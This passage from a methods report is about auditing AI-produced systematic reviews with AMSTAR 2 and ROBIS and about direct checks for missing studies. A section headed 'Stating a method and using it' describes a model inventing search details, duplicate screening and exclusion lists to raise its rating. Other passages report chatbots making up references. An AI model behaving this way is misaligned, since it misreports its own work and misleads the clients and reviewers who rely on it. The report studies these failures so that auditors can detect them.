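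| 10. Funding of the studies | No | The report does not mention it |
| 11*. Meta-analysis methods | Not applicable | There is no meta-analysis |
| 12. Effect of bias on the pooled result | Not applicable | There is no meta-analysis |
| 13*. Bias in the interpretation | Yes | The report warns that the missing patients probably make the benefit look too large |
| 14. Heterogeneity | Yes | The null trial enrolled patients whom earlier treatment had failed |
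| 15*. Publication bias | Not applicable | There is no meta-analysis |
| 16. Conflicts of interest | No | The report does not say who ran the tool or who paid for it |

The report has four critical flaws, and two are enough for an AMSTAR 2 rating of critically low. A ROBIS rater would probably judge it to be at high risk of bias, since the AI tool did not formally assess the trials and the conclusions do not mention the gaps in the methods.

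Most AI-produced syntheses will be rated critically low on AMSTAR 2 whatever their findings, because a "no" on both items 2 and 7 is enough for that rating. The operator typically enters a question rather than a protocol, so item 2 is "no". Deep research tools keep no record of the studies they exclude, so item 7 is also "no".

That rating does not show whether the tool did worse than people would have. Most of the ordinary reviews that Perry and colleagues rated were also critically low, so a client who rejects every synthesis with this label will have to reject much of the human-written literature too.

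The rating also doesn't measure the size or direction of any error. A reader who averaged the nine trials in the report would get a benefit of about 21 per hundred, close to the 20 that all twelve trials would give. Suppose a second report leaves out all the unfavourable evidence and cites nine trials that found a benefit, with an average of 24. It can get the same 16 answers, and so the same rating of critically low. It gets "yes" on item 14 because it contains no heterogeneity to explain.

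Kitchenham and colleagues argue that plausible AI-written reviews are at best equivalent to a review based on an expert's opinion, so it may be unfair to judge such a report as a systematic review. An auditor could reasonably report only that, but the client can also use the item answers to decide which documents to request. The operator may be able to recover the search terms and the list of sources from the tool's history, but nobody can write a protocol after the review is done.

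### How well AI systems perform the steps

Direct comparisons of AI with people help show which "no" answers matter most. In three early comparisons, published by January 2025, searches designed by chatbots missed 68% to 96% of the relevant studies.

Sollini, Pini and colleagues, in *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, tested newer models against their own published review of a radioactive treatment for prostate cancer. That review had started with 4,362 references and included 18 studies. The team used simple prompts to imitate users without special skills. In February 2025, Gemini found none of the 18 studies and invented 30 others. In April, a newer version with a deep research function found 13 and invented none. ChatGPT found 8 in February and 9 in April, and stopped inventing papers.

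The best result left out five of the 18 studies, and its list contained no false entries to alert a reader. These models are about a year and a half old, and Gemini's improvement within two months shows how quickly such figures go out of date. The comparison also covered only one review, and the researchers who judged the models had written that review.

The models did better at extracting data. When Sollini and colleagues supplied the 18 papers, the best model in April filled in 93% of the 198 table entries correctly, compared with 50% for ChatGPT. A customised version of ChatGPT also judged the studies' risk of bias, but its agreement with the human team was only fair (kappa 0.29). None of the models wrote a satisfactory full paper, even when given the human team's data and analyses.

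The most favourable results are for otto-SR, a system that Cao (2025) presented in the preprint *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. The system ran on GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, according to the UBC Wiki. The table combines figures from the preprint's revised abstract.

| Task | Test material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening: eligible studies kept | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
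| Screening: ineligible studies rejected | The same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extraction: correct values | 4,495 values from 7 reviews | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The system also reproduced and updated the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews from 146,276 records. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies may have been published after the original reviews. In the new analyses, two results became statistically significant and a third lost significance.

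If these figures hold up, a model could be a better screener than a typical person. However, two people checked the screening and extraction results before they entered the meta-analyses, so the changed conclusions come from a model and human reviewers together. Cao's conference abstract of May 2026 claims "superhuman performance" without mentioning that check. The revised preprint also limits its claims to screening, extraction and risk of bias, so it doesn't show that the system can design a good search.

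The human comparison may also have been weak. The people in this test kept 81.7% of the eligible studies, while single screeners in the trial of 280 people kept 86.6%. The two tests used different reviews, which could explain the gap. An independent replication would help, but none seems to have appeared.

For risk-of-bias judgements on randomised trials, otto-SR reached an AC2 of 0.98, which isn't comparable with the customised ChatGPT's kappa of 0.29.

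In most tests that use published reviews as the answer key, the model may also have seen the answers already. Sollini and colleagues could not test Grok on extraction because it found their article online and copied the table. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 studies covering 440 such tests. In 99.8% of the tests, the researchers did not report finalizing the test data before they began adjusting their prompts, a basic protection against inflated results.

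An auditor should also ignore claims about a screening tool's accuracy. A tool that rejected all 3,000 records in the hepatitis search would be 99.6% accurate but miss all twelve trials. Kitchenham and colleagues describe a test on 9,695 articles in which the most accurate model missed 63% of the relevant studies. The model that scored best on a measure that penalises missed studies more heavily missed only 6%.

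### Ratings of whole AI-produced reviews

Testing AI on separate tasks doesn't show how good the finished review is. A search of the preprint server arXiv found no study that applied AMSTAR 2 or ROBIS to reviews written entirely by AI, although one may exist in the medical literature.

*Completing A Systematic Review in Hours instead of Months* (2025) reports experts' scores, out of 100, for the output of three AI systems on qualities such as comprehensiveness and writing. In the researchers' own system, a person guides the agents, and an average session took about an hour and a half. A single score like this has the same weakness as a total AMSTAR score, because good prose can make up for missing studies.

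In the closest planned study, *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews*, Jay, Morgan and colleagues will match each AI-assisted health review from 2023 to 2025 with two reviews that do not report any use of AI. Two people will rate every review with AMSTAR 2, and with ROBIS where it applies. The team had begun screening titles and abstracts by December 2025 and expects to publish its findings in mid-2027. Jay and colleagues cite earlier work that found broadly similar AMSTAR 2 scores with and without AI in some settings.

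Their study will provide little evidence about reports like the invented one. It counts a review as AI-assisted if the authors used AI at any stage, even for language editing, though it will classify the reviews by depth of use. It also excludes preprints and any review without a reproducible search strategy. These exclusions make sense for a fair comparison of published reviews, but they remove the reports most likely to fail item 4.

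The main result will be a score from 0 to 13 that leaves out the three items on meta-analysis. Jay and colleagues acknowledge that AMSTAR 2 was not designed to produce a total score, but argue that a score is better than four broad categories for detecting an average difference between groups. They will report the categories too. Their argument is fair for research on groups, but an average won't help a client judge one document. The comparison group may also contain reviews whose authors used AI without saying so, which would probably make the difference look smaller.

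### What RAISE, ARISMA and GUEST add

Jay and colleagues point out that AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS don't cover which AI tool the reviewers used, its version, the prompts, the stage at which they used it or how people supervised it. Several newer guidelines do. RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence SynthEsis) is the most widely supported. According to HIFA's *Joint statement on responsible use of artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis*, Cochrane and three other organisations that produce or support reviews back RAISE and hold that the people who conduct a review remain responsible for it. Slides from the National Academies show that the developers began with a survey that drew 164 responses and have since expanded RAISE to three papers. These cover good practice, building and evaluating AI tools, and choosing and using them.

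ARISMA, a set of guidelines by Moghaddam and Alipour, consists mainly of a reporting checklist and a table of the evidence required before AI can influence each step. GUEST, by Kitchenham and colleagues, has 51 recommendations, 23 of them specific to systematic reviews. The table below shows the additions most useful to an auditor.

| What the guidelines ask for | Source | Why an auditor would want it |
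|---|---|---|
| The model, version, settings and prompts | ARISMA, GUEST | The developer may have changed the model since the synthesis |
| Evidence that the tool works for the task | RAISE, ARISMA, GUEST | A good result in one field may not carry over to another |
| A search that finds a set of known studies | ARISMA | A search that misses known studies probably misses unknown ones too |
| A log of the model's proposed exclusions and of human changes to them | ARISMA | It shows whether anyone disagreed with the model |
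| A new test after any change to the model, prompt or criteria | ARISMA | An earlier test may no longer apply |
| The languages of the records before and after AI filtering | ARISMA | A model may reject more of the papers that are not in English |
| All the human effort and other costs | GUEST | Very little human time suggests that the checking was superficial |

Language matters for the hepatitis review if the null trials appeared in Chinese journals. A system could search in every language and still drop those trials during screening, and neither AMSTAR 2 nor ROBIS has a question that would directly reveal this.

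All three guidelines are written for reviews that people control. ARISMA does not allow a model alone to exclude studies from a review that will support guidelines or a meta-analysis, unless the team has evidence from the same field and explains its decision. GUEST recommends that when reviewers judge risk of bias or synthesise qualitative findings, they use AI only to check human work. A synthesis written almost entirely by AI breaks these rules by design, so an auditor who used them as pass/fail criteria would fail every such synthesis. The guidelines work better as a list of documents to request from the operator.

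The evidence behind them is also thin. Moghaddam and Alipour drew on published research and consulted 21 experts, while Kitchenham and colleagues relied largely on thought experiments and their own experience. Neither team has tested whether syntheses that follow its advice are more accurate. When Cochrane assessed AI tools for a study of its own, otto-SR scored 7 out of 10 for alignment with RAISE, according to other slides from the National Academies. Laser AI scored 6 but was one of the two top-ranked tools, because Cochrane also considered factors such as validation and technical feasibility. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test such tools on screening, extraction and risk-of-bias assessment within Cochrane reviews.

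*PRISMA-LLM* (2026) offers a reporting checklist for AI-assisted reviews, with a workbook to fill in, and Jay and colleagues hope that their results will support a version of AMSTAR for reviews that use language models. Until that version exists, an auditor can attach a short page to the AMSTAR 2 or ROBIS form that records the model and version, the prompts, the number of runs, the logs supplied and who approved the conclusions.

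## What a good rating can miss, and direct checks for completeness and bias

AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS each give most reviews the worst overall rating. Of the 200 reviews that volunteers rated for Lunny and colleagues, 125 (62.5%) were critically low on AMSTAR 2 and 162 (81%) were at high risk of bias on ROBIS. The few good ratings went almost entirely to Cochrane reviews.

| Overall rating | Cochrane reviews (68) | Other reviews (132) |
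|---|---|---|
| AMSTAR 2: high | 38 | 1 |
| AMSTAR 2: moderate | 14 | 1 |
| AMSTAR 2: low or critically low | 16 | 130 |
| ROBIS: low risk | 37 | 1 |
| ROBIS: high risk | 31 | 131 |

The three good ratings in the right-hand column belong to three different reviews, so none of the 132 did well on both tools.

Someone who had not read the 200 reviews could have predicted whether AMSTAR 2 rated them high or moderate, or lower, with 91% accuracy (182 reviews) by assuming that every Cochrane review got a high or moderate rating and every other review a lower one. Cochrane's editorial rules explain part of this. Among the reviews with a meta-analysis, every Cochrane review passed the protocol item, compared with 14% of the others.

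The sample includes many Cochrane reviews, and it is also old. 85% of the 200 reviews dated from before 2018, when few authors could have known about AMSTAR 2. But a client comparing several AI-produced syntheses has no Cochrane reviews among them, so their ratings will probably differ even less than those in the sample.

### Why so many reviews get the lowest rating

Other samples look similar. *Psychometric measurements of AMSTAR 2 in a sample of meta-analyses* (Leclercq, 2019) reports that 195 of 206 meta-analyses in psychology and related fields were rated critically low. It describes this as a floor effect, meaning the scale has too little room at the bottom to tell weak reviews apart. Ratings of the same 206 on the original AMSTAR varied much more, with 51 low, 131 medium and 24 high.

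*AMSTAR 2 overall confidence rating* (Lorenz, Matthias and colleagues, 2020) replied to the letter. The other explanation is that AMSTAR 2 sets a demanding standard that most reviews fail. *The application of AMSTAR2 in 32 overviews of systematic reviews of interventions* (De Santis, Lorenz and colleagues, 2021) looked at ratings of 349 reviews on mental and behavioural disorders and found some support for both sides. It reported that 68% of the reviews were rated critically low and 21% low. Newer reviews did no better than older ones, which suggests a floor effect. But Cochrane reviews made up 60% of those rated high or moderate and only 2% of the rest, so the tool does pick out reviews from an organisation with strict methods.

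The two explanations are compatible. A checklist that gives only 5% of syntheses a good rating may identify the best ones correctly and still be useless for ranking the rest, which are most of what an auditor of AI-produced syntheses has to assess.

Simple arithmetic accounts for much of the floor effect. If reviews met each of the seven critical items 70% of the time, independently, only 8% (0.7⁷) would have no critical flaw and 25% would have exactly one. The remaining 67% would have at least two and be rated critically low, which is close to what De Santis and colleagues found. *Systematic reviews on tranexamic acid in shoulder arthroplasty frequently exhibit reporting bias* gives a real example. It assessed 15 reviews of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding during shoulder replacement. They met a median of 11 of the 16 items, yet 12 were rated critically low, three were rated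 high and none fell in between.

Critics also object to the choice of critical items in AMSTAR 2, especially the protocol and the list of excluded studies, which many reviews fail. In *Different Approaches to Appraising Systematic Reviews of Digital Interventions*, researchers first checked 30 reviews on only these two items as a shortcut to finding the ones rated critically low.

De Santis and colleagues cite a survey in which 242 experts ranked the AMSTAR 2 items and placed the statistical methods, the literature search, and the assessment of bias and heterogeneity highest. AMSTAR 2 treats the protocol and the list of excluded studies as critical items, but not heterogeneity. The items the experts ranked highest are also among those that De Santis and colleagues consider hardest to score.

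AMSTAR 2 users can choose different critical items, but this makes ratings harder to compare. A protocol and a list of excluded studies let readers check the work, which is a good reason to ask for them, but their absence doesn't show how much error a review contains.

Another complaint is that a "yes" or "no" answer can't distinguish missing information from incomplete information. *User experience of applying AMSTAR 2 to appraise systematic reviews* (De Santis, Pieper and colleagues, 2023) attributes this objection to *AMSTAR 2 appraisal of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* (Li, Asemota and colleagues, 2022), which rated 79 of 81 heart failure reviews from leading medical journals as critically low.

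Shakib and Sadia (2026) repeated that exercise in *Methodological Quality of Heart Failure Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* for reviews published from 2021 to 2025. They rated 16 of their 26 reviews critically low, seven low and three moderate, so the ratings can improve. However, they counted a "partial yes" on a critical item as a non-critical weakness. When they counted it as a critical flaw instead, 25 of the 26 were critically low.

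### Whether poor ratings go with wrong answers

A rating that most reviews receive could still be useful if those reviews were wrong more often than the others. Researchers have looked only indirectly for a link between ratings and findings.

Pollock, Fernandes and Hartling (2017), in *Evaluation of AMSTAR to assess the methodological quality of systematic reviews*, rated 95 reviews of treatments for children with the original AMSTAR. They recorded whether each review's main result favoured the treatment, favoured the alternative or was neutral, and placed the review's conclusion on a five-step scale from clear evidence that the treatment works to clear evidence against it. They found no evidence that the ratings were correlated with the results or the conclusions.

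Gates and colleagues looked for the same kind of link in the 30 reviews that their three centres rated with AMSTAR, AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS. Their conference abstract reports no clear relationship between the ratings and the reviews' results or conclusions. The full article, *Quality and risk of bias appraisals of systematic reviews are inconsistent*, adds that it is unclear whether an overview limited to reviews with good ratings would reach different findings.

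Neither study compared the reviews with a correct answer, so they don't show that the ratings are worthless. A review may favour a treatment because the treatment works. The categories are also coarse. A hepatitis review that finds all twelve trials and reports 20 extra cures per hundred counts as favourable, and so does one that misses the two null trials and reports 24. With only 30 reviews, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so Gates and colleagues could easily have missed a weaker link.

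Pollock and colleagues conclude that leaving poorly rated reviews out of an overview may not bias it. That is no reason to think that the reviews kept are more accurate than those left out.

Agreement between appraisal tools does not show that a review is complete, because both tools could agree on a review that had missed the most important trial. According to *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*, overall AMSTAR 2 ratings correlate strongly with overall ROBIS ratings. Leclercq found a correlation of 0.84 between the number of items that meta-analyses met on the old and new versions of AMSTAR. Such correlations would be expected from tools that ask many of the same questions.

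A more convincing test would take questions that several reviews had tried to answer before a very large trial settled them, and check whether the highly rated reviews had come closer to the trial's result. Without such evidence, nobody can translate "critically low" or "high" into a probability that a review's conclusion is right. For AI-produced reviews, the uncertainty about "high" matters more, because getting a good rating is easier than producing a good review.

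### Stating a method and using it

A rater using AMSTAR 2 or ROBIS mostly reads a review's description of its methods. The hypothetical hepatitis report in the previous section, which cites nine of the twelve trials, had four critical flaws. Suppose its operator pastes the AMSTAR 2 checklist into the model and asks for a revision that meets every item, and the model invents any information it lacks.

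| Item | What the model adds | New answer from a rater who trusts the text |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Study designs | A sentence on why randomised trials are the fairest comparison | Yes |
| 4*. Search | Two databases, some search terms and a reason for reading only English | Partial yes |
| 5 and 6. Duplicate work | A statement that two reviewers worked independently and agreed | Yes |
| 7*. Excluded studies | A list of plausible studies, each with a reason | Yes |
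| 9*. Risk of bias | A table that judges every trial on the required points | Yes |
| 10. Funding of the studies | A sentence saying that the trial reports did not name their funders | Yes |
| 16. Conflicts of interest | "None" | Yes |

The missing protocol is now the only critical flaw, so the rating rises from critically low to low. If the operator writes a protocol and registers it shortly before publishing the report, a lenient rater may pass that item too. The rating would then be moderate or high, depending on how the rater treats "partial yes". The report still cites the same nine trials, and nobody has searched for the other three.

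The logs that an auditor should request make it harder for a system to invent a list of exclusions, but the system could invent the logs too, so the auditor still has to repeat a search or two.

This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A developer could use checklist ratings as the reward in training, or an operator could generate ten drafts and keep the one with the best rating. Both methods select for whatever raises ratings with the least work, and reporting that studies were screened in duplicate takes much less work than doing it. A similar pattern has appeared in experiments with language models trained on human approval. People rated the answers more highly although they were no more accurate, and sometimes found the errors harder to spot.

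Something milder may already have happened among human reviewers. The share of heart-failure reviews that met the protocol item rose from 5% in the 2009–2019 sample to 88% in the newer one, and the share listing excluded studies rose from 5% to 46%. But the share that took bias into account when interpreting the results fell from 88% to 35%. Shakib and Sadia suggest that registration and reporting checklists may have led reviewers to put more effort into paperwork and less into judgement.

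They offer this only as a hypothesis, and the caution is justified because different teams rated the two samples. The newer team wanted authors to connect a specific bias to a specific result and didn't accept a general remark that the studies were sound. The two raters also agreed less on this item than on any other (kappa 0.18). The fall could therefore come largely from stricter rating. The rise in protocols is more believable, since 19 of the 26 reviews gave a registration number that anyone can look up.

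An auditor can avoid this problem by testing the synthesis against studies found elsewhere, because the synthesis's wording doesn't affect the result. Three such checks show how much is missing and whether the omissions matter.

### Relative recall: how many known studies did the synthesis find?

Relative recall is the share of a set of known eligible studies that a synthesis includes. To measure it, the auditor lists studies that belong in the synthesis and counts how many of them it includes. If the list has 20 studies and the synthesis includes 14 of them, relative recall is 70%.

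With only 20 studies, luck has a large influence on the result. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the relative recall, n is the number of known studies and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the synthesis found 14 of 20 known studies, the interval for the share of all eligible studies it found runs from about 48% to 85%. A longer list of known studies narrows the interval.

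| Known studies | Included in the synthesis | Relative recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 50 | 35 | 70% | 56% to 81% |
| 100 | 70 | 70% | 60% to 78% |

The interval also assumes that the known studies are a random sample of all eligible studies, which they rarely are. Studies that an auditor can easily find are usually easy for an AI system to find too, so relative recall tends to make a synthesis look more complete than it is. The choice of sources can reduce this problem.

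| Source of known studies | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier systematic reviews on the question | Other people have already judged the studies eligible | The AI system may have copied the list |
| Reference lists of treatment guidelines | Quick to obtain | They favour famous studies |
| Registers of trials | They list trials before anyone knows the results | Some trials never finished or have no published results |
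| Later papers that cite a known study | They can turn up recent work and papers with unusual wording | Most of the papers will be irrelevant |
| An expert in the subject | May know of obscure or foreign studies | May remember the studies that support a favourite view |

An earlier review is the most convenient source, but if the synthesis cites it, a high score shows little more than that the system read the review. The auditor should then rely more on studies published after the review, or on trials from a register. For the hepatitis question, a register might list the two null trials even if their results appeared only in a small journal.

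A careful person without special training can match titles and authors against the synthesis. Someone who knows the subject or has experience with reviews should settle doubtful cases of eligibility. If the question was about adults, a trial in children should come off the list, because the synthesis was right to leave it out. Studies that appeared after the system ran its search should also come off. A trial described in several papers counts once.

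The auditor should choose the list independently and not show it to the operator beforehand. An operator who knows the 20 titles can put them all in the prompt, which would raise relative recall to 100% without improving the search.

### The two-search estimate: how many studies are there in all?

If no earlier review exists, the auditor can run a second search and use its overlap with the synthesis's results to estimate how many relevant studies there are. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish they catch, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch is marked.

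Suppose the synthesis includes 30 eligible studies, the auditor's search finds 24, and 18 studies appear in both. The synthesis therefore has 18 of the auditor's 24 studies, or 75%. If the searches are independent, it should also have about 75% of all the eligible studies, which puts the total at 30 / 0.75 = 40. The usual formula is the same calculation in one step:

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

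Together, the two searches found 36 different studies (30 + 24 − 18), so about four are missing from both. The formula used for relative recall gives a 95% interval of about 55% to 88% for the 75% estimate.

The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, which is a strong assumption. Suppose a synthesis found 30 of 60 eligible studies, and 20 of those it missed are in Chinese journals that neither search covers. The estimate describes only the other 40 studies, so the synthesis appears to have found 75% of the literature instead of half. The estimate also overstates completeness when both searches favour the same studies, as they usually do to some extent.

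The formula can also overestimate the total. If one search covers mainly English journals and the other mainly Chinese ones, they will share few studies even if each is thorough in its own area, and the synthesis will look less complete than it is.

The second search should therefore use a different method from the first but not be limited to a separate part of the literature. If the AI system searched databases by keyword, the auditor could follow citations forwards and backwards from a few central papers, or search trial registers. Running the same AI system again is no better here than it was for screening, and even another company's system may rely on the same index of papers.

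Estimates are unstable for small reviews. If the auditor finds eight hepatitis trials and six of them are among the report's nine, the estimated total is 9 × 8 / 6 = 12, which happens to be right. An overlap of five would have given about 14, and an overlap of seven about 10. When there are only a dozen trials, a list of the missing ones is more useful than an estimate of their number.

This check takes more skill than the relative recall check, though the arithmetic takes only a minute. A medical librarian or an experienced reviewer can design the second search, and someone has to screen its results using the synthesis's eligibility criteria.

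### The direction of omissions: would the missing studies change the answer?

The other two checks treat all missing studies alike, even though some omissions barely matter. In the third check, the auditor looks up the results of the missing studies and adds them to the synthesis's estimate to see how much it changes.

Suppose a synthesis of a treatment for pain includes four trials of equal weight with an average effect of −0.40, where negative numbers mean less pain. The auditor finds two more eligible trials of the same weight, and both found no effect. The new average is

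(4 × −0.40 + 2 × 0) / 6 = −0.27

The treatment now looks a third less effective. If the two missing trials had also averaged −0.40, the estimate would not have changed. The synthesis includes four of the six trials (67%) in both cases, so relative recall doesn't show whether leaving trials out has distorted the estimate.

Real trials seldom have equal weights, so the auditor should weight each one as the original meta-analysis did. If each null trial had half the weight of an included trial, the average would be −1.6 / 5 = −0.32. If each had twice the weight, it would be −1.6 / 8 = −0.20.

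The auditor can also ask how many missing null trials it would take to change the decision. Suppose patients notice an improvement only if the effect is at least 0.20 in size. The four trials' effects add up to −1.6, so adding four null trials of equal weight would shrink the average to −0.20. If the two-search estimate is one missing trial, the conclusion is probably safe. If it is ten, the client should pay for a proper search before relying on the synthesis.

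With a longer list, the auditor can check whether the omissions follow a pattern. Of the 20 known studies, suppose that 12 found a benefit and eight did not, and that the synthesis includes 14 of them as follows:

| Result of the known study | Known | Included | Relative recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a benefit | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Found no benefit | 8 | 3 | 38% |

If the omissions were unrelated to the results, a split favouring the positive studies at least this strongly would occur by chance only about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Reporting only the overall recall of 70% would have hidden this imbalance. The pattern doesn't prove that the system rejected studies because of their results, since the positive studies may have appeared in better-known journals. Either way, the reader sees a disproportionate share of positive studies.

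Someone who can read a results table and calculate a weighted average can do this check for simple outcomes. A statistician or an experienced reviewer is needed to convert results reported on different scales, or to decide whether a missing trial is similar enough to combine with the others. If the synthesis has no meta-analysis, the auditor can still sort the missing studies into those that support the conclusion and those that don't.

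Unpublished trials are harder to deal with. A register may show that a trial of triple therapy with 300 patients finished five years ago and has never reported a result. The auditor can't include its result in the average, but can recalculate the average as if the trial had found no benefit and check whether the conclusion still holds.

The same comparison works within studies that the synthesis does include. If twelve trial reports give figures for side effects and the synthesis mentions them for only three, the auditor can check whether the figures from the other nine make the treatment look worse.

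## What raters without expertise can judge

The original AMSTAR was for people without advanced training in epidemiology, but AMSTAR 2 sometimes requires specialist advice. According to Shea and colleagues, even item 1, on the four parts of PICO, can require knowledge of the subject. Whiting and colleagues designed ROBIS for overview authors, guideline developers and people who carry out reviews, though they say it may help others too.

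A rater who has never heard of immortal time bias, a problem Shea and colleagues warn about in observational studies, won't notice that a review team overlooked it. Suppose a study compares deaths among patients who got triple therapy after a long wait with deaths among patients who never got it. Anyone who died while waiting counts as untreated, so the therapy appears to save lives even if it does nothing.

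A non-expert rater here is a careful reader with no training in review methods or in the review's subject. The available studies mostly tested people who knew something about one or the other.

### A test with 27 volunteers

*Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews* reports the closest test of AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS. Between September 2023 and April 2024, Lunny and colleagues recruited 27 volunteers through Cochrane Engage, a website where people sign up to help with reviews. The volunteers studied training materials on their own, then attended or watched a meeting in which the team worked through an example. Each volunteer rated at least three reviews for practice. A senior reviewer checked these ratings and gave detailed feedback until a full assessment followed the team's decision rules.

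The rules replaced some judgements with instructions for finding a passage. For example, several questions depend on which outcome is the main one. The volunteers used the primary outcome defined in the title, abstract, objectives, introduction or methods. If there was none, they used the outcome in the sample size calculation or the first outcome mentioned. Two raters who follow this rule will usually pick the same outcome, although the first one mentioned may be the one that makes the treatment look best.

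The volunteers also had to support every answer with a quotation and explain their reasoning. They labelled each quotation as clear, weak or contradicted by another passage, or recorded that there was no information. An auditor could easily copy this system and send only the weak and contradicted cases to an expert.

Lunny and colleagues report agreement in 28 rows, some of which combine an AMSTAR 2 item with the matching ROBIS question. Raw agreement was above 70% in 21 rows and above 90% in seven. The lowest figure, 59.4%, was for the search (AMSTAR 2 item 4 and ROBIS question 2.1). Three other critical AMSTAR 2 items fell below 70%: item 9 on risk of bias, item 11 on the meta-analysis and item 13 on interpretation.

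The combined rows all have lower agreement than the single ones, so these figures are not a reliable ranking of how hard the items are.

| Type of row | Number of rows | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AMSTAR 2 item combined with a ROBIS question | 12 | 59.4% | 77.1% |
| A single item or question | 16 | 79.2% | 93.1% |

Raters agreed 64.8% of the time on whether two people extracted the data, a simple question in the combined rows, but 86.8% of the time on whether the search terms were likely to find as many eligible studies as possible, a hard question in the single rows. The most likely explanation is that the team measured agreement differently in the combined rows, for example by requiring raters to match on both tools. Those rows also cover about 35 more reviews than most of the others, which the team does not explain.

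It is also unclear whose ratings the team compared. According to the methods section, the volunteers rated the reviews without seeing other researchers' earlier ratings, and the team then compared the two sets. In the discussion, the team instead describes agreement between senior and junior assessors. Earlier ROBIS ratings were available for only 34 reviews, but the rows for single ROBIS questions cover 127 to 144. Most of those figures must therefore come from another comparison, presumably the one in which a senior assessor checked a volunteer's work.

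This kind of check is weaker evidence than a second independent rating, because a senior assessor who sees a finished answer with a quotation and a reason may accept it even if they would have answered differently on their own. Some of the checkers may also have been former trainees, since seven of the 27 volunteers did well enough to become quality checkers.

The team also did not correct for chance agreement. About 94% of the reviews passed ROBIS question 1.2, on whether the eligibility criteria suit the review question. Two raters who each said "yes" to 94% of reviews at random would agree 89% of the time, so the reported 92% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.3. For the search, 59.4% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.19 if raters answered "yes" half the time. Lunny and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound on what users can expect in routine work at several centres.

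The volunteers also had some expertise. The team recruited people with experience of review methods, and the co-authors whom Lunny and colleagues credit with ratings include physicians, pharmacists and physiotherapists. The study shows that people with this background can learn a set of rules and produce ratings that a supervisor mostly accepts. It can't show how much of this was due to the training, because it had no untrained comparison group.

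### Students who rated individual studies

Several studies tested beginners, but most of these raters assessed primary studies rather than reviews. Rating a review is a different task because the rater has to judge how a team handled many studies, instead of assessing a report of one experiment.

The most informative study is a small randomised experiment by da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017), *Effect of standardized training on the reliability of the Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool*. Four doctoral students of physical therapy, none of whom had assessed risk of bias before, rated 56 trials of physical therapy for knee pain. All four heard an hour-long lecture. Two, chosen at random, also received written instructions for each question and practised on ten articles, which they discussed with an experienced rater. These two trained for about eight hours in total.

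The researchers compared each pair's agreed ratings with those of two experienced raters. The table shows the range of kappas across the questions, calculated with partial credit for near misses.

| | Lecture only | Lecture, instructions and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two students | 0.00 to 0.38 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Agreement with the experienced raters | 0.10 to 0.81 | 0.41 to 0.90 |

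The eight hours of training apparently made a large difference, but the experienced raters had used the same written instructions as the trained pair, which gave that pair an advantage. With only two students in each group, some of the difference may also come from the individuals. The improvement in agreement with the experienced raters was statistically significant on only two questions, one about missing patients and the other about whether the people enrolling patients could foresee the next treatment.

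Two non-experts can agree with each other and still often differ from experts. When judging whether the people measuring outcomes knew who had received which treatment, the two trained students agreed perfectly with each other, but their kappa with the experienced raters was only 0.41. An auditor should therefore have an expert rate a few of the same syntheses.

Shorter training was less successful. In *Inter-rater and test–retest reliability of quality assessments by novice student raters* (Oremus, Oremus and colleagues, 2012), ten neuroscience students attended a 90-minute session, then worked in pairs to assess 78 articles about memory and thinking after electroconvulsive therapy. They used two older checklists, one for trials and one for observational studies. Kappa on the trial checklist ranged from 0.13 to 0.56.

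The students did better at judging whether a trial's method of randomisation was appropriate (0.56) than whether its method of blinding was (0.17). Oremus and colleagues suspect that some students answered "yes" for blinding when a report said "double blind" without explaining how the blinding worked. Requiring a quotation that describes the method for every "yes" would probably have prevented this.

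Two months later, each student rated half of their articles again. Their total scores for trials agreed better with their own earlier scores (0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement) than with their partner's (0.32). Each student seems to have interpreted the vague questions in their own way and done so consistently. This is encouraging, because giving raters a shared interpretation is easier than correcting carelessness.

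Inexperience doesn't fully explain the low agreement. Oremus and colleagues cite a report in which 16 raters with four months to ten years of experience used the same checklist for observational studies. Their kappas were below 0.50 on eight of the checklist's nine questions.

Experts also disagree when they have no shared procedure. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, participants gave their first impressions of the evidence on 16 outcomes before applying GRADE, a system for rating how certain evidence is. Agreement between two raters was 0.31 among 10 students of research methods and 0.27 among 15 members of the group that develops GRADE.

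General teaching in critical appraisal helps, but not enough. *Impact of Evidence‐Based Dentistry Education on Dental Students' Critical Appraisal Skills* followed 81 students through 4.5 or 16 hours of teaching. Their agreement with an expert rose from slightly worse than chance (a kappa of −0.06) to only fair (0.27). The physical therapy students did better after about eight hours, perhaps because they had practised with written rules for the kind of trial they later rated.

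All of these students had some relevant background. The physical therapy students, for example, were rating physical therapy trials, so a member of the public might need more help. None of the raters in these studies assessed an AI-produced synthesis.

### Which items need an expert

A client can split the checklist between an expert and a non-expert. The table below shows a proposed, untested split, with asterisks marking the critical AMSTAR 2 items. Some items could reasonably go to the other rater.

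| What the rater needs | AMSTAR 2 items | ROBIS questions |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to find a passage | 5, 6, 7*, 10, 16 | 2.2, 2.5, 3.1, 3.5 |
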